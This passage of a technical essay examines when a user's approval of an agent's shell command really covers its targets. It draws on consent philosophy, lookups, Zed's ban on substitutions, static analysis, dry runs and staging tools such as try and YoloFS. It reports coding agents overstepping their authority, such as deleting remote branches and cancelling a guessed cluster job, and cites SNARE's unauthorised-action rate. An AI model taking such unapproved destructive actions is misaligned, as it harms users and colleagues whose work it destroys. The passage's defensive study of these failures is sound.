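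Ana can also accept only risks that are hers to accept. In one of Manson's examples, a person lends out an item without knowing that its co-owner has already sold it. The consent is clear but permits nothing, because the person no longer has the right to give it. Ana's approval also permits nothing if the command would stop a colleague's program on a shared server, however well she understands the command.

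The hardest objection is that nobody ever knows the full effects of an action. Manson calls the idea of fully informed consent "nonsense", and O'Neill agrees that the search for perfect specificity is bound to fail, because one can always add more detail. In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill also argue that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that, in practice, people asked to consent to every decision would do so as habitually as they click through cookie banners.

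Manson replies to the problem of ignorance by arguing that only some details matter. Suppose a patient agrees to a blood test and the syringe turns out to come from Scotland. She never agreed to a Scottish syringe, but she did permit its use, because where a syringe comes from has no bearing on her rights. She did have to understand that someone would puncture her skin, because that requires her permission. Similarly, Ana doesn't need to know each file's size or the order of deletion, but she does need to know whether the files are build output or documents, because she meant to give up only the build output.

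Ana might keep handwritten notes in the build folder and not mention them. Manson describes a disagreement about whether such unspoken restrictions count. If consent is a state of mind, they do, and an agent that deletes the notes oversteps her permission, though it may not be to blame. They don't count if consent is a public act.

The philosopher Tom Dougherty has a version of the public view that avoids the original problem, even though the clean-up command with an empty variable literally means "delete everything". Woodard explains in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* that, for Dougherty, an action falls within someone's consent if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting the consent as covering it. This includes evidence that the recipient has a duty to gather, for instance by asking. The task was to clear a build folder, which is overwhelming evidence that Ana didn't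 mean the whole disk, and checking the variable would have taken a second.

Woodard objects that this standard is very demanding and makes disputes hard to settle, since the two sides will often disagree about which evidence matters. She also suspects that it confuses what a person permitted with whether someone else could reasonably act on that permission. Both criticisms seem fair, and a reviewer at an approval prompt needs a simpler standard.

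### When a description is enough

The objections don't rule out a more modest principle, that an approval covers the targets within limits the approver understood and accepted. In practice, this means a description is enough when the approver would accept anything that could plausibly fit it.

To apply the test, a reviewer considers every target the command might act on, given what they know about the machine. They then ask whether they would still approve the command if the prompt named the worst of these targets. The third premise of the argument matters only some of the time, because a description can pass the test even when the reviewer can't tell exactly what it picks out.

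| Command | Worst plausible target | Is the description enough? |
|---|---|---|
| `find . -name "*.pyc" -delete` | Compiled Python files in the wrong project, which Python normally recreates | Yes |
| `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` | Everything the user is able to delete | No |
| `rm -rf "${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*` | The contents of some other folder, if the variable holds the wrong path | Only if the reviewer knows what set the variable |
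| `kill $(lsof -ti :3000)` | A browser with unsaved work in one of its tabs | Only if the user can afford to lose that work |
| `kill $(lsof -ti :3000 -sTCP:LISTEN)` | A different server that the user had forgotten about | Usually |

The test concerns the target at the moment of approval, not everything that might follow. Manson shows why a broader version would fail. Someone may consent to a casual encounter and regret it when the other person pesters them for weeks. They would have refused if they had known, but their consent was still valid. Similarly, if Ana regrets deleting her build output because the next build takes an hour, she still approved the deletion.

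How likely does a bad target have to be before it counts as plausible? *Toward a Science of Intent* suggests making the answer depend on the stakes. In its probabilistic version of the envelope, an agent may act without asking only if

Pr(the action is within its authority) ≥ α(R)

where R measures how severe the action is and the threshold α never falls as R rises. The agent can therefore delete a cache on fairly weak evidence but needs to be almost certain before it deletes a folder of documents. Small probabilities also add up, which matters for saved rules. If a command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting an empty variable and an agent runs it 20 times each working day, one should expect an accident about every ten weeks.

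The main weakness of the test is that reviewers may not know what could fit the description. Someone who doesn't know that Bash replaces an unset variable with nothing won't think of `/*` as a possible target, and will approve the command. The plausible targets depend on the machine, not on what the reviewer can think of, so people who design harnesses can often apply the test better than the people who answer the prompts.

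A reviewer who can't apply it can always refuse. *Contentment is not consent*, an article on disability law, argues that valid consent requires understanding the relevant information, but an objection has force even when the person couldn't have given valid consent. Ana can say no without finding out what `BUILD_DIR` holds.

### Targets that the user never named

In the cases so far, the user has at least seen the description that determined the target. An agent can also start from a vague request and choose the target itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples of what the model that reviews commands in auto mode should block, both adapted from an internal log of incidents.

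In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete those. The user had not said how old a branch had to be. Anthropic would block the deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The request also fails the test, since a remote branch that looks old may hold a colleague's unfinished work.

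In the other case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent looked up the jobs there, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic blocks this because the user may have meant a different job and the chosen one could have belonged to someone else.

"My job" is almost certainly a referential description in Donnellan's sense. The user had a particular job in mind, and the agent replaced it with the best match for a search. The resulting command might well contain an exact job number and no indirect names. A reviewer could still approve it without knowing whose job it would cancel, much as Ralph could know Ortcutt's name without connecting it to the man in the brown hat. An exact identifier helps only if the reviewer can recognise it. Payment rules tie approval to a payee and an amount, which people usually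 can recognise.

Anthropic's rule for these cases is that whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user approves it. Taken literally, this is too strict, because an agent can make hundreds of small choices in a task and the user would accept almost any option for most of them. The rule works much better for choices where some plausible options would be unacceptable, as with the branches and the job.

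The two agents should have asked different questions. *DelegationBench* (2026), which measures when AI agents should ask before acting, separates a lack of permission from a lack of information. The user who wanted a job cancelled had clearly permitted the agent to cancel one job, and the agent only needed to know which one. In the case of the branches, it was unclear whether the user had permitted any remote deletion. A complete list of the matching branches would have been useful, but the agent would still have needed to ask whether the user meant to include remote branches.

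*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) would probably count both cases as overeager. It compares an agent's actions with the user's "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. An agent that resolves an ambiguity with an unjustified assumption, without telling the user, can count as violating that mandate. According to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), agents have to guess at the mandate because users rarely list what is off limits.

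Such guesses often go wrong in tests. *SNARE* (2026) ran harmless tasks on four coding agents with five models each, and 19.51% of them led to unauthorised extra actions. The scenarios were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

A correct guess doesn't give the agent permission either. If the job with the most similar name had been the right one, the user would have got what they wanted, but the agent would still have risked acting on someone else's job. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that participants often rated the result as successful but still regretted that the agent had acted without permission. The study calls this "delegation regret" and found it strongest in a task that involved email. Even participants who had explicitly requested an action expected the agent to check with them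 before the final step.

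## Working out the target before the command runs

A reviewer shouldn't have to guess what `BUILD_DIR` holds. The shell can expand the clean-up command and pass the result to a program that only prints it:

`printf '%s\n' "$BUILD_DIR"/*`

Bash fills in the variable and the asterisk as it would for `rm`, and `printf` writes each resulting word on its own line. If the variable holds the expected path, the output is `/home/ana/shop/build/app.js` and `/home/ana/shop/build/index.html`, and the literal command is `rm -rf` followed by those two paths. If the variable is empty, the output lists top-level folders such as `/bin`, `/etc` and `/home`, and Ana can see the problem without knowing any Bash.

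The lookup has to use the same variables and the same current directory as the deletion. The harness can arrange this more easily than Ana can, because it starts the shell that will run the command.

### Lookups that change nothing

People often put `echo` in front of a command instead, which is less safe. In `echo rm -rf old && rm -rf new`, the shell prints the first `rm` command but runs the second. `echo` also separates words with spaces, so a file called `my notes.txt` looks like two files.

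For port 3000, the lookup is `lsof -i :3000`, without the `-t` that would limit the output to process IDs. It might list `node`, process 4121, as listening on the port and `firefox`, process 95655, as connected to it, both belonging to Ana. The original command would then become `kill 4121 95655`, but she wants `kill 4121`. Because many developer tools run on Node, the name `node` may not be enough to identify the server. `ps -o user,lstart,args -p 4121` adds the process's start time and full command line.

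| Indirect name | Read-only lookup | What the lookup can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Variable with a wildcard | `printf '%s\n' "$BUILD_DIR"/*` | The contents of any folders it lists |
| Path that may contain a link | `realpath "$BUILD_DIR/"` | Links further down in the folder |
| Port | `lsof -i :3000` | Other users' processes, if the lookup lacks administrator rights |
| Process name | `pgrep -a node` | Unsaved work in those processes |
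| Branches on a Git server | `git ls-remote --heads origin 'feature/*'` | Who last worked on each branch, and when |
| Active Kubernetes cluster | `kubectl config current-context` | Whether that cluster serves customers |

`realpath` follows every link in a path and prints the resulting path. Zed's *Sandboxing*, a guide to the agent built into the Zed code editor, explains why this matters for permissions. An agent that can write to a folder can replace an item in it with a link, so that the same path leads somewhere else. Zed therefore needs absolute paths that contain no links when it grants access to files.

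The command `find "$BUILD_DIR/" -type l` lists the links inside a folder, which the folder's real path doesn't show. A similar listing on Windows would have shown the 614 junctions before the September 2026 deletion, although someone would still have had to realise that the new script followed them.

Some programs have a dry-run mode of their own, but `rm` doesn't, so a separate lookup is especially useful there.

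### Restating the command with literal names

An agent can do the lookup itself and then propose a new command. For example, it runs `lsof -i :3000`, identifies process 4121 as the development server, and asks to run `kill 4121`. This approach works with any harness. It can also correct mistakes in the original command, which in this case would have stopped the browser too.

The instructions in *terminal_tool.rs*, the source file for Zed's terminal tool, tell the model to resolve variables and inner commands before running a command, or to ask the user for the literal value. Like Claude Code, Zed starts a new shell for each command, so an absolute path is safer than a variable set in an earlier call. The agent can often avoid the shell by using other tools. According to Zed's *Tools*, `find_path` lists the files that match a wildcard, and `delete_path` deletes the file or folder at a given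 path.

Literal commands have problems too. Bash treats the unquoted brackets in `rm -rf src/[id]` as a pattern, so a command that looks literal deletes `src/i` and `src/d` if they exist. A list of 3,000 file names is exact, but nobody will read it. Shortening it to `rm -rf /home/ana/shop/build` changes what the command does, because it also removes hidden files and the folder itself. `rm -rf /home/ana/shop/build/*` is a reasonable compromise. It still contains a wildcard, but Ana can see which folder it is limited to, and she can approve it if she would accept losing anything there.

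`kill 4121` is exact but means nothing to someone who hasn't seen the lookup, so the prompt has to include the process's name and owner. If the model supplies those details, it may have misread the output or copied the wrong number. A harness that runs the lookup itself avoids these errors, and it can give the same facts to a second model if one is reviewing in the user's place.

### Zed's ban on substitutions

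Zed also enforces its instruction in many cases. Feldman, in *Reject shell substitutions in terminal tool commands*, describes the rule. Zed rejects a command that contains any of the following:

- a variable, written `$VAR` or `${VAR}`
- an inner command, written `$(...)` or in backticks
- arithmetic, written `$((...))`
- process substitution, written `<(...)` or `>(...)`, which lets a program use another command's output or input as if it were a file

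Both running examples break this rule. The model receives an error message telling it to resolve the values or ask the user for them.

According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, permission rules are text patterns that Zed compares with the command as written. They therefore can't match a value that the shell hasn't filled in yet, as Feldman's release notes point out.

The same change also applies to commands that start by setting a variable. In `PAGER=blah git log`, `PAGER=blah` sets a variable for Git alone, and Git displays its output with whatever program `PAGER` specifies. A rule that allows commands starting with `git` no longer covers this command, so Zed prompts the user for approval.

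The ban's main drawback is that it blocks harmless commands. `echo $HOME` only prints the path of the home directory, but Zed rejects it even when it is set to ask the user to approve every command. Ana can't overrule the rejection, because no prompt appears. The model then needs at least one more call to find the value. Feldman gives no figures for how often this happens or how well models recover.

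The ban also leaves gaps. It doesn't cover wildcards, so it doesn't block `rm -rf *`, and it doesn't block `pkill node` or `make clean` either. It doesn't apply if the user has allowed every terminal command and set no rules that forbid commands or require a prompt. Zed then relies on a few built-in blocks for commands such as `rm -rf /*` and `rm -rf $HOME`. These also compare text, so they would probably miss Ana's clean-up command when its variable is empty.

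This exception fits the reason for the ban, because there are no patterns for a substitution to evade. But it removes the protection from people who see no prompts, who appear often in the reports Zhong and colleagues collected. The ban is most useful for making the agent restate its commands for a person who will read them.

### What static analysis can prove

Static analysis examines a program's text to find out what the program could do, without running it. ShellCheck, the most widely used static analysis tool for shell scripts, looks for patterns that often cause trouble. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, tried it on the core of Valve's Steam script. ShellCheck warned about the deletion and suggested the `:?` safeguard against an empty variable. It would probably give the same advice about Ana's clean-up command, which has the same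 pattern.

However, ShellCheck doesn't work out what a script does. The researchers wrote two repairs for the Steam script that differ by one character. Both find the folder's real path and compare it with `/`. The first deletes the folder's contents only if the path isn't `/`. The second has a mistyped operator, so it deletes them only if the path is `/`. ShellCheck couldn't recognise the first as safe or the second as certainly wrong.

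Telling them apart requires an exact definition of how the shell behaves. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) provides one, called Smoosh. Smoosh is a mathematical description of the shell language that also runs as a working shell, so the researchers could compare it with seven existing shells. IMDEA Software (2020), announcing a talk on the work, reports that Smoosh followed the POSIX standard for Unix shells most closely across three test suites. Smoosh also includes a tool that traces a command step by step.

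A definition of the shell doesn't cover what programs such as `rm` do, and those programs make most of the changes, so an analyser also needs a specification of each program's effects. For example, `rm` without options succeeds if its argument is a simple file and fails if the argument is a folder or doesn't exist (*Caruca*, 2025). Experts usually write these specifications by hand, but *Caruca* derives them from records of the requests a program makes to the operating system.

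Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, combine these parts in a system called SaSh. It uses symbolic execution, which means following a script with symbols in place of the values it can't know. It analyses the Steam script like this:

1. `STEAMROOT` gets an unknown value, x, from an inner command that changes to the script's folder.
2. The change of folder can succeed or fail, so SaSh follows both possibilities.
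3. If it succeeds, x is the path of the folder. If it fails, x is empty.
4. When SaSh reaches the deletion, more than 300 lines later, it looks up the specification of `rm` and records everything matching `x/*` as deleted.
5. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true, checks whether the deletion can reach a critical path. It can if x is empty, because `x/*` is then `/*`.

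SaSh found the problem in the full 450-line script in 4.8 seconds and gave no such warning about a repaired version.

The researchers tested SaSh on 61 scripts with 116 documented bugs. It found 115 of them, while ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42. On the corrected scripts, SaSh dropped all its warnings about those bugs, whereas ShellCheck repeated seven. This comparison probably favors SaSh, because the researchers based its eight bug classes on a review of the same scripts. The 70 new bugs it found in 44 open-source projects are better evidence. Maintainers had accepted 27 of the proposed fixes when the paper was written.

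SaSh's analysis has several limits. It handles `eval`, which runs a piece of text as a command, only if it can determine the whole text in advance. It follows most loops for only three iterations by default. If it has no specification for a program, it assumes that the program has no effects. That assumption reduces false warnings in a bug-finding tool, but it would be dangerous at an approval prompt, where `./list-old-files.sh` would count as harmless whatever it did.

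Recognizing the one bug that SaSh missed requires knowing what the developer intended. With a certain option, a Debian installation script prints a list of packages and then deletes the folder the user named. Deleting a folder the user names is often legitimate, so the code alone doesn't show that this deletion is a mistake.

SaSh finds bugs that could affect a script's users in general, but Ana wants to know what one command will do on her machine. That can be easier, because a harness can read the current value of `BUILD_DIR` instead of considering every possible value. In *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues took a similar approach to making scripts run faster. Their system analyses a script while running it, because variables and inner commands depend on the current state of the shell and its files.

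### Checking commands and edits for errors

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested much simpler checks, which take milliseconds and don't use a second model. The study distinguishes clean failures, in which an action has no effect and the agent finds out, from silent failures, in which an action affects the wrong target and no error is reported. To count them, Althoubi specified the correct result of each action before running the tests.

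The shell test used 9,930 commands for 482 installed tools. A fifth of them were valid examples from tldr, a collection of community cheat sheets. The rest were split equally among four faults: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option or an invalid short option. The checker used Bash to test the syntax, looked for the program on the machine and compared the options with the program's help text.

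The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The checks on syntax and program names caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms involved real options that the checker had failed to extract from the help text. Althoubi reduced the false alarm rate to 7.0% without catching fewer errors by ignoring options with several letters after a single dash. But none of the artificial errors had that form, so the test couldn't have shown whether the change makes the checker miss such errors.

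False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, because most real commands are probably valid. All 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid. If one command in 50 were invalid, then in every 1,000 commands the original checker would catch about 19 of the 20 invalid ones and wrongly flag 98 valid ones. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and giving a warning for a doubtful option.

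These checks test whether a command is valid, not what it will act on. `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` has correct syntax, `rm` exists, and `-r` and `-f` are real options, so the command passes whether the variable is set or empty. `kill $(lsof -ti :3000)` also passes. Althoubi acknowledges that the checker cannot catch a valid command with a harmful effect. An invalid command often fails with an error anyway, so the checks probably do more to save the agent time than to protect Ana's files.

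The study's results on code edits are more informative about indirect names because different edit formats identify their targets in different ways. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and simulated small changes to a file after an agent reads it but before the edit arrives. Some changes shifted lines and others altered the indentation.

| How the edit names its target | Correct edits | Silent edits in the wrong place |
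|---|---|---|
| Exact text from the file | 17.6% | 0% |
| Text from the file, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| The most similar text in the file | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| A diff, which quotes the lines around each change | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Function name (in unchanged files) | 87.3% | 12.7% |

An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 overwrites whatever is on those lines when it runs. After the lines shifted by one, such edits silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that identified a function by name went to the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because a file can contain several functions with the same name. Edits that quoted exact text never silently went to the wrong place. If the text had changed, the tool found no match and the agent could try again.

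The drawback of this safety is that exact matching succeeded in only 17.6% of the trials with changed files. The safety also depends on refusing an edit when the quoted text appears more than once. When Althoubi let the tool use the first match, 2.0% of edits silently went to the wrong place. Accepting similar text was fairly safe for single edits, but the silent failure rate was 39% for edits with several parts, where each part quotes less text.

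Althoubi also built a stricter tool, Robust-Apply. It applies an edit only if it finds a unique match, or a near match that scores at least 0.90 for similarity and at least 0.20 above the runner-up. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it succeeded on only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for the tool that accepted similar text.

The changes to the files were artificial, and Althoubi examined only nine edits from a real model, so these rates don't measure how often agents corrupt files in everyday use. The rates differed between formats because a tool can compare quoted text with the file but has nothing to compare when it gets only a line number, and that reason should still apply elsewhere. A process number has the same weakness, because nothing in `kill 4121` confirms that process 4121 is the development server.

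### Commands that no lookup can resolve

Resolving `$(...)` means running the inner command, so a harness could keep a list of inner commands that are safe to run, such as `lsof`. The list would have to account for options, because `find` normally just lists files but removes them when given `-delete`. Running the inner command early can also produce the wrong target. `$(mktemp -d)` creates a new folder each time it runs, so the preview would show a different folder from the one the real command uses.

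Rice's theorem also implies that no general procedure can correctly determine what every possible program will do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a script would delete Ana's documents. We could take any program that leaves the documents alone and write a script that runs it and then deletes them. The script would delete the documents only if the program finished, so the checker could tell us whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

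The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and many everyday commands are easy to analyse. For example, `rm -rf /home/ana/shop/build` simply deletes a named folder. How a harness handles the unknown cases matters more in practice. SaSh treats an unknown program as harmless, and Zed rejects a command that contains a substitution. For approval prompts, it is better to show the reviewer which part is unresolved, because Ana may have written `./list-old-files.sh` herself and know what it does.

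Even a correct lookup can be out of date by the time the command runs. If the unresolved part is a long build script that nobody remembers, the most direct way to learn what it does is to run it somewhere it can't change the real files.

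## Dry runs and trial runs on a staged copy

Before setting up a safe place to run an unfamiliar script, it is worth checking whether it has a dry-run mode, which reports what the script would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that `git clean` would delete. How reliable the report is depends on how much of the program's real work its developers chose to simulate.

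A trial run actually executes the command, but on a staged copy that stands in for the real file system. A separate program holds the changes back until someone accepts them. This works for commands with no dry-run mode, including long build scripts. But it takes more time than a dry run, and it holds back only certain kinds of change, mostly changes to files.

### What each dry run works from

Some dry runs examine the real files or servers, while others hardly look beyond the command itself.

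| Command | What the dry run consults | What its output leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `git clean -n` | The working folder and Git's ignore rules | The names of files inside a folder that Git would delete whole |
| `rsync --dry-run` | The files on both sides of the copy | Realistic transfer figures, because it sends no file contents |
| `make -n` | The Makefile and the dates of the files | What the commands it prints would do |
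| `kubectl --dry-run=client` | The user's own configuration | The cluster's checks and default settings |
| `kubectl --dry-run=server` | The live cluster | What the cluster does after saving a change |
| `terraform plan` | The configuration, Terraform's records and the live cloud resources | Values that the cloud provider assigns later |
| `Remove-Item -Recurse -WhatIf` | The files on disk | The contents of a folder it would delete |
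| A database change, then a rollback | The real database | Anything the change does outside the database |

An agent can easily, and accidentally, preview a slightly different command from the one it proposes. According to Git's manual, `git clean` normally doesn't enter untracked folders without `-d`, and it leaves ignored files alone without `-x`. Developers often keep passwords in an ignored file called `.env`. If an agent runs `git clean -n` and then proposes `git clean -fdx`, the preview might list two stray log files while the real command also deletes the passwords. The real command normally needs `-f` and the preview doesn't, so the agent has to edit the command after the preview. A harness can avoid the mismatch by adding `-n` to the exact command under review.

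rsync copies files between folders or machines. With `--delete`, it also removes files from the destination that the source lacks, and rsync's manual strongly recommends a dry run before using that option. The program compares the two sides as it would in a real run. Its developers treat any difference between the itemised list from a dry run and the list from a real run as a bug, apart from deliberate trickery and system errors. Suppose Ana mirrors an external disk to a folder of photographs, and the disk isn't connected. The source folder may then be empty, and the dry run lists every photograph as a deletion. She could also add `--max-delete=100`, which makes rsync skip all further deletions after the first hundred.

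`make -n` prints the commands in a Makefile instead of running them, but GNU's manual warns that make still runs any line that begins with `+` or contains `$(MAKE)`. `$(MAKE)` starts a second copy of make, often for a subfolder, and that copy has to run before it can print its own commands. But make runs the whole line, so if the line is `rm -rf old && $(MAKE) -C docs`, `make -n` deletes the folder `old`. manpagez's *Instead of Executing Recipes*, a copy of the same manual, adds that make still runs any commands needed to update included makefiles. A harness therefore shouldn't treat `make -n` as read-only in a project that the user doesn't trust.

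The printed commands can also contain indirect names. If the Makefile contains `rm -rf $(BUILD_DIR)/*`, make fills in the variable and prints the full path, or `rm -rf /*` if the variable is empty. But if the developer wrote `$$BUILD_DIR`, which leaves the shell to fill in the variable, make prints `rm -rf $BUILD_DIR/*`, and Ana still has to find out what `$BUILD_DIR` refers to.

### Dry runs that involve a server

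`kubectl`, the command-line tool for Kubernetes clusters, has two kinds of dry run. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the local kind doesn't contact the server. It therefore skips the server's validation and its admission controllers, which can change or reject a request before the cluster accepts it. An invalid name can pass the local dry run and then fail in the real run.

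A server-side dry run sends the request to the cluster, which returns either an error or the object as it would have applied it. According to Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, the cluster runs its admission controllers, fills in default values and validates the result, but doesn't save it.

A dry run that calls admission controllers is risky if one of them has effects of its own, such as recording each request in another system. Kubernetes tells developers of such controllers to remove the side effects during dry runs and to declare that they have done so. *KEP-576*, the design proposal for the feature, has the server reject the whole dry run if it involves a controller that doesn't support dry runs. That seems right, because a missing preview does less harm than a preview that changes something. The cluster still relies on the developers' declarations being true.

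Even an accurate server-side dry run can leave out what Ana needs to know. For `kubectl delete deployment web`, it confirms that the deployment exists and that the cluster would accept the request, but it doesn't show whether customers are using the application. It would also succeed on the wrong cluster if that cluster had a deployment named `web`.

`terraform plan` lists the cloud resources, such as servers and databases, that Terraform would create, change, replace or destroy. It marks values that don't exist yet, such as a new server's address, as "(known after apply)". A reviewer can't fully check a firewall rule that depends on such an address. The cloud provider may also reject a change that looked fine in the plan, for example because of a quota, after Terraform has already made other changes.

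Replacements deserve the most attention in a plan. Terraform can't make some changes to an existing database, so it destroys the database and creates an empty one. The plan lists this, but it is easy to overlook among dozens of harmless changes. Terraform can also save a plan, and it won't apply that plan if its records have changed since.

### Partial simulations and real transactions

Many PowerShell commands that change something accept `-WhatIf`. `Remove-Item -WhatIf` interprets any wildcards and prints the full path of each item it would delete. If square brackets in a path did cause the loss of the F: drive described earlier, this option would probably have shown the wrong target.

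Previewing a PowerShell script with `-WhatIf` can still delete files, even if the script supports the setting. PowerShell passes the setting on to its own commands but not to ordinary programs, so if the script runs `git clean -fdx`, Git deletes files during the preview. A file deletion through one of Windows's programming libraries also goes ahead.

Databases offer something closer to a trial run. Most can group changes into a transaction, and other users normally can't see those changes until someone commits them. Ana can start a transaction, delete the old orders, see how many rows the database removed, look at what is left and then roll everything back. The count is exact for that moment because the database actually deleted the rows.

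The trial still has side effects. The deleted rows stay locked until the rollback, so other programs have to wait to change them. A trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically when data changes, may contact another system. In MySQL, `DROP TABLE` commits the transaction immediately, so a later rollback doesn't bring the table back.

### How try holds back a command's changes

Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, do for files roughly what a transaction does for a database. Their Linux program, try, goes in front of an ordinary command, as in `try rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`. It uses copy-on-write, which means that a program reads the original files and gets its own copy of a file only when it changes it. The process has six steps:

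1. try creates an empty temporary folder, called the upper layer. The real file system is the lower layer.
2. OverlayFS, a part of the Linux kernel, merges the two layers into one view. A program that opens a file gets the version in the upper layer if there is one, and otherwise the real file.
3. try starts the command with this merged view as its entire file system.
4. If the command changes a file, OverlayFS puts the new version in the upper layer. If it deletes a file, OverlayFS puts a marker there, called a whiteout, which hides the real file from the command.
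5. When the command ends, try goes through the upper layer and lists the files that the command added, modified or deleted.
6. The user applies the changes, inspects them or discards them. To apply them, try moves the new files into place and deletes the real files that have whiteouts.

If `BUILD_DIR` holds the right path, the upper layer contains whiteouts for `app.js` and `index.html`, and Ana sees two deletions. For the dangerous case, Lamprou and colleagues use a model-written clean-up script that can fail in the same way as Valve's Steam script. In their example, `try` lists `/home` and `/etc` among the deletions and prompts the user before applying them, while the real files are still in place.

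An older tool, *maybe*, intercepts a command's attempts to change files and reports success without carrying them out (Kitt, 2016). It then lists the attempts and offers to run the command again for real. A script that writes a file and reads it back would presumably find nothing there, so the trial could go differently from the real run. With try, the script finds its file in the upper layer. Try can also apply the changes without running the command again, because it already has the results.

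This makes try useful for targets that aren't determined until a command runs. In `try sh -c 'git pull && make clean'`, Git downloads the new Makefile into the upper layer, and make then reads it from there. The inner shell is necessary because `try git pull && make clean` would stage only the download and then run the clean-up on the real files. Putting `echo` in front of a compound command causes the same problem. If an agent sends its commands one at a time, try can store the changes from one command under a name and run the next on top of them.

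Links are also less of a problem. If `BUILD_DIR` leads through a link to a folder of photographs, `rm` deletes the photographs in the merged view and the list shows them under their real location, so the reviewer doesn't have to know that the link exists.

### How try compares with built-in dry runs

Lamprou and colleagues compared `try` with the dry-run modes of `git clean`, `patch`, `rename`, `rsync` and `stow`. The reported effects matched except in two cases. For `rename`, the difference was only in presentation, because `try` lists a renamed file as a deletion and a creation. When the researchers used the `rsync` option that writes a log file, the dry run left effects out of that file, and `try` reported them.

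Five well-established programs are a small and favourable sample, but the result suggests that a good built-in dry run is usually accurate. The dry runs were also faster, averaging 0.03 seconds against 0.26 seconds for try. A quarter of a second hardly matters at an approval prompt, but try adds more time when the command does a lot of work. On five scripts written by ChatGPT, for tasks such as compressing 10,000 files, try took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as an ordinary run.

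The trial can still differ from an ordinary run. The command runs with apparent administrator rights, so it can write to some files that are normally read-only. But it can't switch to another user's account, which some installation programs need to do. Lamprou and colleagues designed the `try` tool to catch mistakes, and malicious programs written to get around it are outside its scope.

try lets users apply some changes and discard others. One colleague ran a training job and kept only the files for the best version of the model. A partial choice can be inconsistent, as when someone accepts a new file but not the new folder that contains it, and try then issues a warning.

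Long lists of changes are a more common problem. An add-on sends the list to a language model for a summary that puts the most important changes first. This may help, but the summary can omit an important deletion, so the approval prompt should still give access to the full list.

Colleagues and students told the researchers that they often discarded changes because the command had written outside the expected folder or had changed many more files than expected. For example, `chmod +x *` marked every file in a folder as executable. Ana could notice either problem without understanding the command. These are anecdotes from people close to the project, though, and the paper has no figures on how often users applied changes they should have discarded.

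### YoloFS and the agent's own mistakes

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues propose, applies the same idea to a whole session with an agent. A single upper layer would mix the changes from all the commands, so YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what that command changed. If the agent sees something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. Only the user can commit changes, and at the end of the session they review what remains and commit it, discard it or leave it staged.

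YoloFS stores new file contents in a separate folder and keeps a map of where the contents of each changed path are. A path can lead to a stored file, to an original file or folder that may have had a different name, or to nothing. A journal records every change to the map. The paper illustrates this with a folder `a` containing the files `x`, `y` and `z`, and a program that makes six requests to the operating system:

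| Request | Change to the map | What the agent sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Empty `a/x` | `a/x` leads to stored file 1 | `a/x` (empty), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| Write new text to `a/x` | None, because the text goes into stored file 1 | `a/x` (new text), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| Delete `a/y` | `a/y` leads to nothing | `a/x` (new text), `a/z` |
| Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` leads to stored file 1, and `a/x` to nothing | `a/y` (new text), `a/z` |
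| Create the folder `c` | `c` leads to stored folder 2 | `a/y` (new text), `a/z`, `c` (empty) |
| Move the folder `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` leads to the original folder `a`, and `a` to nothing | `c/b/y` (new text), `c/b/z` |

The real folder still contains `x`, `y` and `z`, unchanged. For the review, YoloFS replays the journal and compares the result with the real files. It reports that `a` is now `c/b`, that `x` is gone and that `y` has changed. This summary is much easier to read than six separate requests.

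The short report can also be slightly misleading. It lists one deleted file and one modified file, but committing the changes would destroy the original text of both, because the program rewrote `x` and then replaced all of `y` with the new text. Ana would see this by comparing the old and new contents, but not by reading only the list of names.

YoloFS can undo a change to a file but not a read, so it asks for permission before certain reads. When the malicious `cargo build` described earlier tries to read the user's SSH key, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path and the operation. If nobody answers in time, it denies the request.

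The user can turn an answer into a rule for that path, and the rule applies to every command that touches the path. Rules based on the text of a command are harder to get right. When Codex proposed its long script for replacing one word, it also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would have allowed in-place edits to any file. Path rules also leave a gap by default, because YoloFS doesn't ask about files inside the project. An agent can therefore read the passwords in a project's `.env` file unless the user adds a rule.

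### What the YoloFS experiments measured

To test whether agents notice damage, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command did something destructive. A code formatter deleted documentation, for example, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Three projects used a readable script, five hid the behaviour behind Makefiles or chains of scripts, and three used compiled programs without source code. The researchers ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS and did not tell it to look for harmful changes.

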